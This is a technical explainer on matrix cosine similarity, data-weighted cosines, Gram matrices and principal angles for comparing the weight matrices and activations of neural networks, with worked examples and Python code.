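# Matrix cosine similarity and related alignment measures for comparing the linear maps that neural networks learn

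## What is being compared when two learned maps are compared

Matrix cosine similarity is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how nearly two matrices of the same shape are multiples of one another. Researchers use it and related scores to compare what two neural networks, or two parts of one network, have learned. The matrices hold weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model contains hundreds of these matrices, each with millions of entries, so it is hard to compare them without reducing each comparison to a single number. But two matrices can be similar in some respects and not others, and the scores differ in which respects they measure.

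### Linear maps in a network

A linear map turns one vector into another so that scaling the input scales the output by the same factor, and the output for x + y is the output for x plus the output for y. Any such map can be written as a matrix. A matrix W with m rows and n columns turns a vector x of n numbers into a vector Wx of m numbers, and column j of W is the output for an input with a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. A neural network alternates linear maps with simple nonlinear steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero (the ReLU function). The vectors it produces along the way are called its activations.

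The simplest comparison is between one weight matrix and its counterpart in another network. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, one can also compare products of weight matrices. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer reads from that vector through one linear map and adds its result back through another. An attention head, the part that moves information between tokens, has four weight matrices, but *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that they act only in two products. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what the head copies. When the head attends to a token with vector x, it adds a multiple of W_O W_V x to the destination token's vector. The QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, determines where the head attends. The raw attention score of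 a destination x for a source y is xᵀW_QᵀW_K y. The QK matrix is used to turn two vectors into a number, not to map one vector to another, but one can still decompose it and compare it like any other matrix.

The products are the right things to compare because the factors are not unique. Replacing W_V with GW_V and W_O with W_O G⁻¹, for any invertible G, leaves the head's behavior unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the same freedom for queries and keys. Both products also have a much lower rank than their size suggests. In the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), an OV matrix is 768 by 768 but has a rank of only 128, so a head can respond to 128 independent directions out of 768.

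Another kind of map is the update ΔW that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, makes to a weight matrix. It equals the fine-tuned matrix minus the original. *Witness Overlap* (2026) compares these updates, one matrix at a time, between models that descend from a common ancestor. The subtraction removes what the models inherited, which would otherwise dominate the score.

Some maps are fitted to convert one network's activations into another's, and belong to neither network. To find such a map, a researcher can run the same inputs through both networks, record the activations as matrices X and Y with one row per input, and look for the matrix M that brings XM closest to Y. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of this fit. Linear regression allows any M, while the orthogonal Procrustes method allows only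 rotations and reflections. The quality of the fit is itself a common measure of similarity.

### Directions, strengths and subspaces

The cosine of two vectors a and b is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It is 1 if they point the same way, as (3, 4) and (6, 8) do, 0 if they are perpendicular, as (3, 4) and (4, −3) are, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths. The matrix cosine applies the same formula to two matrices, treating each as a list of its entries.

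That formula treats a matrix as a bag of entries. To see what the matrix does, one takes it apart with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any W as a sum of rank-one pieces, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … The vᵢ are input directions of length 1, all perpendicular to each other. The uᵢ are output directions of the same kind, and each σᵢ is a strength. A piece measures how much of the input lies along vᵢ, multiplies that amount by σᵢ, and puts out that much of uᵢ. The input directions with nonzero strength span the read subspace (the row space, in textbooks) and the matching output directions span the write subspace (the column space). For example:

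```
W = | 3  0 |     WᵀW = | 25  0 |     WWᵀ = |  9  12 |
    | 4  0 |           |  0  0 |           | 12  16 |
```

This W sends (1, 0) to (3, 4), which has length 5, and sends (0, 1) to zero. Its SVD therefore has one piece, with v = (1, 0), u = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 5. The read subspace is the horizontal axis and the write subspace is the line through (0.6, 0.8).

The two other matrices are Gram matrices. The entries of WᵀW are inner products of the columns of W, and those of WWᵀ are inner products of its rows. WᵀW equals 25vvᵀ, so it keeps the input direction and the squared strength but loses the output direction. WWᵀ equals 25uuᵀ and loses the input direction instead. In general xᵀWᵀWx = ‖Wx‖², so the read Gram matrix, WᵀW, determines the length of the map's output for every input but not its direction. Bushnaq and colleagues build both matrices for the OV matrix of each head, and suggest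 picturing each as an ellipsoid whose axes are the scaled singular vectors. Activations also have Gram matrices. If X has one row of activations per input, the entries of XXᵀ are the inner products between the network's representations of every pair of inputs.

Much of the literature writes vectors as rows and multiplies them by matrices on the right. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, the left singular vectors of a head's value-output matrix are therefore the input directions and the right ones are the output directions, the reverse of the convention here. *SVD-Attention* (2026) likewise writes the QK matrix as W_q W_kᵀ. Anyone who takes a formula from one paper and code from another can mistakenly compare one head's input directions with another head's output directions.

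### Three questions

Saying that two learned maps are alike can mean that they do the same thing to each input, that they read from and write to the same directions, or that the networks around them compute the same function. One of these claims can be true while another is false, even in a very small network. Let a network have two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no nonlinear step, so that its output is W₂W₁x. Let I be the identity matrix and S the matrix that swaps a vector's two coordinates.

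| Network | W₁ | W₂ | What the network does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | I | I | Leaves the input unchanged |
| B | S | S | Leaves the input unchanged |
| C | I | S | Swaps the two coordinates |

The first-layer maps of A and B are different. A's leaves (1, 0) unchanged, while B's sends it to (0, 1), and the cosine between the two matrices is 0. Yet the read and write Gram matrices are I for both maps, so they read and write the same directions with the same strengths. The two networks also compute the same function. A and C have identical first-layer maps but compute different functions because of what happens after that layer.

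A and B differ in their pairing, that is, in which input direction goes with which output direction. Any 2 × 2 matrix of full rank reads the whole plane, so A and B are guaranteed to read the same subspace. Two attention heads that used the same two directions out of 768 would have no such guarantee, and their pairings could still differ. Bushnaq and colleagues compare raw OV matrices alongside the Gram matrices for this reason. The write subspaces can also differ. If network A is given two spare hidden units and its computation is moved onto them, the new first layer writes to directions perpendicular to the old ones while the output stays the same.

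*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the general case for two-layer linear networks. For any invertible Q, the weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ give the same function as W₁ and W₂, but with different hidden activations. Nonlinear networks also have much of this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same.

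The same paper gives a reason not to expect elephants from ordinary training. Among the linear networks that solve a task with the smallest total squared weights, hidden activations can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so their Gram matrix is fixed. Solutions that resist noise in the weights are similarly constrained. For a given pair of trained networks, similarity in function and similarity in internals need to be measured separately, because agreement on one does not establish agreement on the other.

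Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two classifiers give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. Matching outputs don't establish whether the activations match. They may not even establish that the two networks compute the same function, since the test inputs may have been too easy to expose a difference. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, illustrate this with backdoors, behaviours that a rare trigger sets off and ordinary test data never reveal.

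The same problem applies to single maps. If two matrices differ only along directions in which the activations never vary, no input from the data will show the difference. Whether this difference should count depends on whether one cares about only the inputs that occur or all possible inputs, and a comparison should state which.

### Shared coordinates

Comparing two matrices entry by entry assumes that they share coordinates, so that axis 17, for example, means the same thing in both. Two heads in one model share coordinates because they read from and write to the same residual stream. Two fine-tunes of one base model also share them in practice, but two networks trained from different random starts do not.

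Nothing in the architecture distinguishes one hidden neuron from another. Before training, neurons 17 and 403 differ only in their random weights, and those weights influence which of them learns to detect, say, a vertical edge. A different random start gives a different assignment. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged, and 1,024 neurons can be ordered in 1,024! ways, a number with more than 2,600 digits. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) concludes that a neuron or direction in one network has no immediate counterpart at the same index in another.

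The coordinates of the residual stream are even less constrained. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. For an idealised class of such networks, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that after a typical change of coordinates, no single axis of one stream matches any single axis of the other, although both streams carry the same information.

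McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured the mismatch between nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, trained from different random seeds. For pairs of copies, McCann fitted the rotation R that best mapped one model's residual-stream activations onto the other's. The distance ‖R − I‖ was within 0.1% of √(2 × 512) = 32, the value for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. This means the diagonal of R averages about zero, so an axis in one model is, on average, unrelated to the same-numbered axis in the other. Reordering the axes so that none stayed in place would also give 32, so this distance can't distinguish a reordering from a more general rotation. McCann also moved a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many feature directions, from one copy to another. It reconstructed the new activations worse than a constant guess would. After one fitted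 rotation, its explained variance was within 0.025 of what an autoencoder achieves on its own model.

The claim that the copies need aligning is better supported than McCann's conclusion that the rotation is uniformly random. The paper reports that feature directions from different seeds have an average best-match cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, but under a uniformly random rotation of 512 dimensions, even the best of several thousand candidates should reach only about 0.2.

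Two runs that start from the same weights can still end up with axes that don't correspond, because a different order of training data can make them diverge. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment on pairs of runs that split off from a common checkpoint. The test was whether a straight line between the two final sets of weights passed only through networks with low error, which suggests that their axes still correspond. Only the smallest network, trained on MNIST, passed when the runs split at the start of training. Two larger image classifiers had to share part of their training first, 3% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Fine-tunes of one base model share all of its original training, so they should easily pass the same test.

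Two maps can also share coordinates on only one side. For example, the first layers of two image classifiers read the same pixels, but their output neurons may be in different orders. If P is the matrix that reorders the neurons, then (PW)ᵀ(PW) = WᵀW, so one can still compare what the two layers read, though not what they write.

### A clash of terms

In linear algebra, matrices A and B are similar if B = P⁻¹AP for some invertible P, which makes them the same map written in two coordinate systems. Changing the residual stream's coordinates transforms an OV matrix in this way. Two matrices can be similar in this sense and still have a cosine of 0, such as the matrix that keeps only the first coordinate of a vector and the one that keeps only the second. Conversely, A and 2A have a cosine of 1 but usually are not similar, because their eigenvalues differ. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use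 "matrix similarity" differently, to mean the cosine of the flattened weights.

The table below matches each question to its scores. Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other, and subspace overlap summarises those angles in one number. Tensor similarity is a cosine between whole networks of a special kind. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), another common score, compares the Gram matrices of activations to address a related question, whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar to each other.

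| Question | Kind of score | Coordinates that must match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the maps do the same thing to each input? | Matrix cosine, plain or weighted by the data | Input and output side of the map |
| Do they read and write the same directions? | Principal angles, subspace overlap, or the matrix cosine of Gram matrices | Input side for reading, output side for writing |
| Do the networks compute the same function? | Comparison of outputs on the same inputs; tensor similarity, for networks of multiplicative layers | Only the inputs and outputs of the whole network |

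## The cosine between two matrices

A researcher who asks whether two maps do the same thing to each input usually starts with the matrix cosine. For matrices A and B of the same shape, it is:

```
cos(A, B) = tr(AᵀB) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)
```

The numerator is the Frobenius inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It equals tr(AᵀB) because the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of a square matrix, and entry j on the diagonal of AᵀB is the inner product of column j of A with column j of B. The Frobenius norm ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries.

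Psychologists used the score to compare the results of two factor analyses long before it was applied to neural networks. Abdi (2022), in *Congruence*, traces it to Cyril Burt, who called it the unadjusted correlation. Abdi credits Ledyard Tucker with the name congruence coefficient. Ramsay, ten Berge and Styan (1984), in *Matrix Correlation*, call it the inner product correlation, and Bushnaq and colleagues call it the Frobenius cosine similarity.

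### Range, scale and distance

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of the inner product is at most ‖A‖‖B‖, so the score lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 exactly when B = cA for some positive c. It is −1 exactly when B = cA for some negative c, and the two maps then send every input in opposite directions.

Multiplying either matrix by a positive number doesn't change the cosine. Two fine-tuning updates can have a cosine of 1 even if one is a hundred times larger and has a hundred times the effect, so the two norms are worth reporting alongside the cosine.

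The score also measures a distance. Let Â and B̂ be the two matrices after dividing each by its norm. Then:

```
‖Â − B̂‖² = ‖Â‖² + ‖B̂‖² − 2 tr(ÂᵀB̂) = 2 − 2 cos(A, B)
```

Ranking pairs of matrices by cosine thus gives the same order as ranking them by the distance between their normalised versions. The multiple of B closest to A is cB, with c = tr(AᵀB)/‖B‖², and its distance from A is √(1 − cos²) times ‖A‖. This distance is 14% of ‖A‖ at a cosine of 0.99, 31% at 0.95 and 60% at 0.8, so matrices with a cosine close to 1 can still differ considerably. Whether a cosine of 0.2 is high depends on the cosines typical of unrelated matrices of the same size.

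Some methods, such as many clustering algorithms, need a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance from A to C is never longer than the distance through B. One minus the cosine doesn't obey it, but the angle, arccos of the cosine, does, as the supplement to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* proves. So if A and B have a cosine of 0.9, and B and C do too, the cosine between A and C must be at least 0.62. If the first two cosines are 0.7, the third can be slightly below zero, so a chain of moderate similarities doesn't guarantee that the matrices at its ends are similar. Hameed, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation*, use the angle because the triangle inequality lets them bound the angle between two matrices by the sum of the angles along a chain of intermediate ones.

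A score of 0 is harder to interpret than a score of 1. If AᵀB is the zero matrix, the two maps' outputs lie in perpendicular subspaces and the score is 0. But the score is also 0 when agreement on some inputs cancels disagreement on others. The identity and swap matrices from the earlier three-network example score 0 because both leave (1, 1) unchanged but give opposite outputs for (1, −1). Ramsay and colleagues require a matrix correlation to be 0 exactly when AᵀB is the zero matrix. They state that the inner product correlation meets this condition, but the example shows that it can be 0 when AᵀB is not.

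### Which pieces count

The singular value decomposition gives a more detailed account of where a score comes from. Write A as the sum of pieces σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, as before, and B as the sum of pieces τⱼpⱼqⱼᵀ, with strengths τⱼ, output directions pⱼ and input directions qⱼ. The inner product of two sums is the sum of the inner products of all pairs, and for a single pair of pieces without their strengths it is:

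```
tr((uvᵀ)ᵀ pqᵀ) = tr(v (uᵀp) qᵀ) = (u·p)(v·q)
```

Putting the strengths back gives:

```
tr(AᵀB) = Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢ τⱼ (uᵢ·pⱼ)(vᵢ·qⱼ)
```

A pair of pieces contributes only if its input directions and its output directions both at least partly match. If two pieces have the same input direction but perpendicular output directions, the pair adds nothing. The two cosines are multiplied, so a cosine of 0.7 on each side counts as 0.49. The matrix cosine therefore detects differences in which input directions are paired with which output directions, while the cosine of two Gram matrices does not.

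Strong pieces affect the cosine much more than weak ones, because the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values. For example, if A and B each have one piece of strength 10 and 25 pieces of strength 1, and they share the strong piece but their weak pieces are all perpendicular, then the inner product is 100 and each squared norm is 125. The cosine is 0.8, even though only one of the 26 pieces in each matrix matches.

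The strengths also limit how high the score can be. Ramsay and colleagues give a bound that John von Neumann proved in 1937. With both lists of singular values in descending order, tr(AᵀB) is at most σ₁τ₁ + σ₂τ₂ + … . A matrix with one piece can therefore score at most 0.1 against a matrix with 100 equally strong pieces, even if its piece is one of the 100. A low score between a concentrated update and a diffuse one may be due only to this difference in spread.

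One remedy in *Matrix Correlation* is to set every nonzero singular value to 1 before taking the cosine, so that only directions matter. Another is to raise the singular values to a power between 0 and 1, which gives a range of measures between the first remedy and the ordinary cosine. The first remedy is risky for a full-rank weight matrix, because the matrix's weakest components may be little more than noise left over from random initialization, and they would count as much as the strongest. It makes more sense for matrices whose rank is low by design, such as OV matrices.

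### What the score means for random inputs

So far the matrix cosine looks like a comparison of entries. It also has a meaning in terms of what the maps do. Draw an input x from a standard Gaussian, so that its coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Feed it to both maps and take the inner product of the outputs. The expected value of that inner product is tr(AᵀB). The proof takes three lines:

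```
(Ax)·(Bx) = xᵀAᵀBx = Σᵢ Σⱼ (AᵀB)ᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ
E[xᵢxⱼ] = 1 if i = j, and 0 otherwise
E[(Ax)·(Bx)] = Σᵢ (AᵀB)ᵢᵢ = tr(AᵀB)
```

Setting B equal to A shows that the expected squared length of Ax is ‖A‖². The matrix cosine is therefore the expected inner product of the two outputs, divided by the product of their root-mean-square lengths. The error percentages above also apply to the outputs. At a cosine of 0.95, the outputs of the best rescaled version of B differ from A's by a root-mean-square error of 31%.

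The proof uses the Gaussian only in its second line, so any inputs with the same second moments, such as vectors of random signs, would give the same result. The distribution matters more for nonlinear networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues extend the result to networks whose outputs are polynomials of their inputs, where it also depends on the higher moments.

The matrix cosine is not the average, over inputs, of the cosine between the two outputs. Take two maps that agree on the first coordinate and disagree on the sign of the second:

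```
A = | 3  0 |     B = | 3   0 |
    | 0  1 |         | 0  −1 |
```

The inner product is 9 − 1 = 8 and each norm is √10, so the matrix cosine is 0.8. The average cosine between Ax and Bx over Gaussian inputs is 0.5. The matrix cosine is higher because it gives more weight to inputs that produce long outputs, which here are the inputs along the first axis, where the two maps agree.

### Weighting by real activations

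Unlike samples from a standard Gaussian, real activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that an unweighted score can mislead for this reason.

The remedy is to repeat the proof with the second moments that the data have. Let S be the matrix of expected products E[xxᵀ], whose entry in row i and column j is E[xᵢxⱼ]. The expected inner product of the outputs becomes tr(ASBᵀ), and the data-weighted matrix cosine is:

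```
cos_S(A, B) = tr(ASBᵀ) / √( tr(ASAᵀ) · tr(BSBᵀ) )
```

If S is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary matrix cosine. Ramsay and colleagues had already used this idea in 1984. They define their inner product as tr(AᵀWBN), where N weights the columns and W weights the rows. Using S for N gives the formula above. Comparisons of networks could also use W to weight each output direction by how strongly later layers respond to it.

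Consider again A = diag(3, 1) and B = diag(3, −1). If the two input coordinates are uncorrelated and have second moments 1 and s, respectively, the data-weighted cosine between A and B is (9 − s)/(9 + s).

| Second moment along the second axis (s) | Data-weighted cosine |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0 |
| 81 | −0.8 |

The same two matrices can therefore look identical, unrelated or nearly opposite, and each score is correct for a different set of inputs. A second moment 81 times as large means typical values are nine times as large.

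Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well a score that assumes Gaussian inputs reflects networks' behaviour on other inputs. They trained small networks with multiplicative layers to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine different distributions. They compared the Gaussian-based score for pairs of networks with the cosine between the networks' actual outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions. It fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10. That number was practically never the second-largest, so many of the weights did not affect the answer. This is encouraging for the unweighted score, but four inputs are an easy test, because a residual stream with hundreds of coordinates can have many more directions in which the data hardly vary.

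Bushnaq and colleagues compute the weighting by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular axes along which data vary most. Applied to any pair of maps, their recipe runs as follows:

1. Run the model on a sample of inputs and record the activations that enter the map, as a matrix X with one row per token.
2. Subtract the mean activation from every row.
3. Decompose the result as X = UDZᵀ. The columns of Z are the principal axes, and the diagonal matrix D holds the amount of variation along each.
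4. Compute AZD and BZD, which express each map in terms of the principal axes and scale each axis by its variation.
5. Take the ordinary matrix cosine of AZD and BZD.

This works because (AZD)(BZD)ᵀ = AZD²ZᵀBᵀ = AXᵀXBᵀ, and XᵀX is the second-moment matrix of the centred activations times the number of tokens, which cancels in the cosine. In Python:

```python
import numpy as np

def matrix_cosine(A, B):
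    return (A * B).sum() / (np.linalg.norm(A) * np.linalg.norm(B))

def data_weighted_cosine(A, B, X, centre=True):
    # A, B: one row per output, one column per input
    # X: one row of activations per token
    if centre:
        X = X - X.mean(axis=0)
    _, d, Zt = np.linalg.svd(X, full_matrices=False)
    return matrix_cosine((A @ Zt.T) * d, (B @ Zt.T) * d)
```

Two methods are quicker than PCA when only the score is needed. The first adds up XᵀX in batches and computes tr(ASBᵀ) directly. The second applies both maps to the recorded activations and takes the matrix cosine of the two tables of outputs. *Generalized Shape Metrics* justifies the second method by showing that an average over sampled inputs approximates the expected inner product over the whole distribution. PCA is useful for also seeing which axes the score comes from, or for building Gram matrices from the weighted maps,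 as Bushnaq and colleagues do.

The score depends on which inputs are sampled. A sample with too few tokens gives zero weight to the directions it misses. A deliberately narrow sample can still be useful. Bushnaq and colleagues sometimes keep only the tokens on which a particular part of the attention mechanism matters, to compare what the heads move in those cases. If the two maps come from different models, the models' activations will also differ, so the researcher has to choose one model's S or average the two. The score compares the maps alone only if both receive the same hypothetical inputs.

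When activations are missing, a fine-tuning update Δ can sometimes be used to estimate S. The gradient of a linear layer is an average of products gzᵀ, where z is an input to the layer and g is the gradient at its output, so the rows of Δ are combinations of the layer's training inputs. Hameed and colleagues prove that under simplified training (gradient descent on the full dataset at a fixed learning rate), the angle between ΔᵀΔ and S is at most the sum of three error angles. They found all three to be relatively small in a vision transformer fine-tuned on eight tasks. The method recovers S only up to a constant, which cancels in the cosine. But ΔᵀΔ is a poor choice for weighting Δ itself, because it squares the singular values of Δ and makes the largest components dominate the score even more.

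### One layer or all of them

A model has many weight matrices, and one can compute a cosine for each or flatten them all into a single vector. The flattened score is a weighted sum of the scores for the individual layers:

```
cos(all layers) = Σ wₗ cos(Aₗ, Bₗ),   where wₗ = ‖Aₗ‖‖Bₗ‖ / (‖A‖‖B‖)
```

Layers with large norms dominate this sum in the same way that large singular values dominate within a layer. If the earlier matrices diag(3, 1) and diag(3, −1) represent two models, each with two single-weight layers, the flattened score is 0.8 even though the second layers are exact opposites.

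*Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) compares, layer by layer, the updates behind task-specific models with an update for following instructions. About 90% of the layers had a cosine above 0.95, and only a few fell below 0.9. In Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, the least similar layers mostly came after layer 20. A single cosine computed over all layers would probably have been high and would not have shown that the difference was concentrated in a few of them. The paper treats the layers above 0.95 as shared and discards them when it isolates the task-specific part. This is a reasonable heuristic, but at a cosine of 0.95, rescaling one update to match the other still leaves a 31% error.

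One reason to use less than the whole model is to save computation. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) picks the most informative layer and multiplies its flattened update by a random Gaussian matrix to get a much shorter vector. Random projection roughly preserves cosines. For unrelated updates, the typical error is about 1/√k if k numbers remain, or 0.03 for k = 1,000. Choosing one layer is a larger simplification, since the cosine then doesn't measure similarity in the other layers. The paper also reports that its map of cosines between tasks looked too uniform to reveal groups of related tasks, while a score based on mutual information did reveal them. It criticizes the cosine for ignoring magnitude, but a large component common to all the updates could also make the map look uniform. Subtracting the average update before comparing would test for that.

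Per-layer scores are the safer default because one can combine them later but cannot recover them from a total. Data weighting requires them anyway, since each layer has its own inputs and therefore its own S.

### Biases, normalisation scales and centring

Many linear layers add a constant vector a, the bias, so they compute Ax + a. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues include the bias by putting a 1 in front of every input and attaching a to A as an extra first column. For standard Gaussian inputs, this adds a·b to the inner product tr(AᵀB), where b is the other map's bias.

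Whether to include biases depends on whether one centres the activations. A bias shifts every output by the same amount, so subtracting the mean output removes it. Subtracting the mean activation from the inputs is equivalent. In the extended version, centring turns the constant 1 into 0, so the bias column gets no weight. The PCA recipe with centring therefore leaves the biases out.

Centring the activations can change the sign of the score. Suppose the activations have variance 1 along both axes and a mean of (0, 10). The uncentred second moments are 1 and 101, and A = diag(3, 1) and B = diag(3, −1) score −0.84. After centring, both second moments are 1 and the score is 0.8. The uncentred score mostly measures what the maps do to one vector, the mean.

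The centred score is better for comparing how outputs change from one input to another, and Klabunde and colleagues point out that many measures for comparing activations assume centred data. The uncentred score is better for measuring how far apart the full outputs are. Hameed and colleagues need the uncentred version because they want merged weights W that keep Wz close to each original model's output for the layer's inputs z. They call their matrix a covariance for brevity, but note that it is strictly a second-moment matrix. Other papers may use "covariance" in the same loose sense without explaining it, so it is best to check the formula or the code.

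Normalisation layers raise a similar question. They rescale each activation vector to a standard size and then multiply its coordinates by a vector of learned scales, g. The next linear map therefore applies A·diag(g) to the normalised vector, and training can produce the same product with different choices of A and g. For example, a map with weights (1, 1) and scales (1, 1) computes the same function as one with weights (0.1, 1) and scales (10, 1), but the cosine between their weights is 0.77. Multiplying each column of the matrix by its scale before comparing removes this discrepancy. If the normalisation layer also adds a constant vector, the product of A and that vector becomes part of the bias.

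When both maps share the same scales, as two maps that read from one normalisation layer do, the data-weighted cosine is the same whether or not the matrices include those scales. This is because it stays the same under every invertible change of input coordinates, as long as the change is applied to both maps and to the activations. The activations must therefore be recorded before the scales if the matrices include them, and after the scales if not. The plain matrix cosine is unchanged only by rotations and reflections.

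One can also centre the entries of the matrices themselves, which turns the cosine into a correlation coefficient, as Abdi notes. This should make little difference for weight matrices, whose entries usually average close to zero, but it makes a large difference for matrices whose entries are mostly positive. Wu, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Test of Covariance and Correlation Matrices*, compared a 5 × 5 matrix that had 1s on the diagonal and positive entries elsewhere with a copy that had random noise between 0 and 0.5 added to the off-diagonal entries. Many of the original entries were smaller than the noise, yet the matrix cosine was 0.92. It was 0.94 when they counted each symmetric pair of entries once, 0.95 when they also left out the diagonal, and 0.87 when they first factored each matrix into triangular form. Subtracting the mean from the off-diagonal entries before taking the cosine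 lowers the 0.95 to about 0.68.

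## Principal angles and the overlap of subspaces

Two maps can respond to the same few input directions and still have a matrix cosine close to 0. To check whether two maps share input or output directions, researchers compare the subspaces those directions span. Comparing two k-dimensional subspaces takes k angles, called the principal angles, whereas comparing two lines takes only one.

### Matching directions pair by pair

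Camille Jordan described principal angles in 1875. Harold Hotelling reached them from statistics in 1936 with his canonical correlations, which are the cosines of the principal angles between the column spaces of two data tables. *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces* (Björck and Golub, 1973) defines them by a repeated search. The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. The second, θ₂, is found the same way, except that each new vector must be perpendicular to the one already chosen from its subspace. The search continues until the smaller subspace has no directions left. No principal angle exceeds 90°, because reversing one of the two vectors turns an obtuse angle into an acute one.

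Two planes in three dimensions that meet at 60° have principal angles of 0° and 60°. The planes share a line, so the first principal vector is the same in both and θ₁ is 0°. Each plane then has only one direction left, perpendicular to that line, and these two directions are 60° apart, so θ₂ is 60°.

The number of zero angles is the dimension of the two subspaces' intersection, and all the angles are 90° exactly when the subspaces are perpendicular. *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) also points out that the vectors that realise the angles are not unique, although the angles are. If several angles are equal, many choices of vectors give the same angles, so an individual pair may not be meaningful.

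Nobody has to carry out the search in practice. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find a basis of perpendicular unit vectors for each subspace and put the vectors into the columns of Q_A and Q_B. For the k strongest read directions of a weight matrix, these are its first k right singular vectors, and for the write directions its first k left ones.
2. Compute M = Q_AᵀQ_B, which holds the inner products between the two bases.
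3. Take the singular values of M. They are the cosines of the principal angles, with the smallest angle first.

This works because every unit vector in the first subspace has the form Q_A y and every unit vector in the second has the form Q_B z, where y and z have length 1. Their inner product is yᵀMz, and its maximum is the largest singular value of M. Maximizing again, with the new y and z perpendicular to the previous ones, gives the next singular value.

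For the two planes, let A be the horizontal plane with basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Let B have the basis (0.6, 0.4, 0.69) and (−0.8, 0.3, 0.52), rounded to two decimals. Then:

```
M = | 0.6  −0.8 |     singular values: 1 and 0.5
    | 0.4   0.3 |
```

The singular values of M are 1 and 1/2, the cosines of 0° and 60°, though neither is an entry of M. Choosing a different orthonormal basis for either plane would change the entries of M but not its singular values.

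### Very small angles

The cosine measures angles close to zero poorly, because cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2 there. In double precision, neighbouring numbers near 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so the cosine of any angle below about 10⁻⁸ radians rounds to 1. *Investigating Hamiltonian Dynamics by the Method of Covariant Lyapunov Vectors* (2025) reports this limit from computations. In single precision, the limit is a few ten-thousandths of a radian.

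Björck and Golub's remedy is to compute the sines of the principal angles. Subtracting from each column of Q_B its projection onto the subspace spanned by the columns of Q_A leaves (I − Q_AQ_Aᵀ)Q_B, whose singular values are these sines. Near zero, a sine is almost equal to its angle. In a test on a computer with 27-bit precision, they used two subspaces that shared one vector, so the smallest angle was exactly 0. The computed cosine was 0.99999991, which corresponds to an angle of 0.0004 radians, while the computed sine was 0 to eight decimal places.

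Angles computed from sines lose accuracy in the same way near 90°. *Principal angles between subspaces in an A-based scalar product* (Knyazev and Argentati, 2002) therefore combines the two methods, and `subspace_angles` in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, uses this combined method. The function compares column spaces, so a user must pass Wᵀ for each map to compare the input directions the maps use. It returns the largest angle first.

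An error of 0.0004 radians in a small angle barely changes its squared cosine, so it is negligible in most comparisons of networks. It matters when measuring how far very light fine-tuning has rotated a subspace.

### From a list to a single number

With k = 128, few readers want the whole list of principal angles, so the table gives four common summaries for the two planes and for two other pairs of two-dimensional subspaces. The last pair can only exist in a space of at least four dimensions.

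| Summary | Formula | 0° and 60° | 0° and 90° | 45° and 45° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest cosine | cos θ₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Subspace overlap | (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of cosines | cos θ₁ × … × cos θₖ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grassmann distance | √(θ₁² + … + θₖ²), in radians | 1.05 | 1.57 | 1.11 |

The largest cosine is 1 whenever the subspaces have any direction in common, even if they otherwise differ. Two planes in three dimensions always share a direction, so their largest cosine is always 1. *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions* (Ye and Lim, 2014) excludes the corresponding sine from its table of distances because that sine can be zero for two different subspaces.

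The product of cosines is the factor by which projecting one subspace onto the other shrinks areas, or volumes in higher dimensions. If one subspace contains a direction perpendicular to the whole of the other, the product is 0. It also falls quickly as k grows. If 128 principal angles are all 10°, the product is 0.14, though the overlap is 0.97.

The Grassmann distance is the length of the shortest path that rotates one subspace into the other, and it obeys the triangle inequality. Its maximum for k principal angles is √k × π/2, so distances for different k aren't comparable unless each is divided by its maximum. For example, the undivided distance is 1.97 both for 128 angles of 10° and for two angles of 80°.

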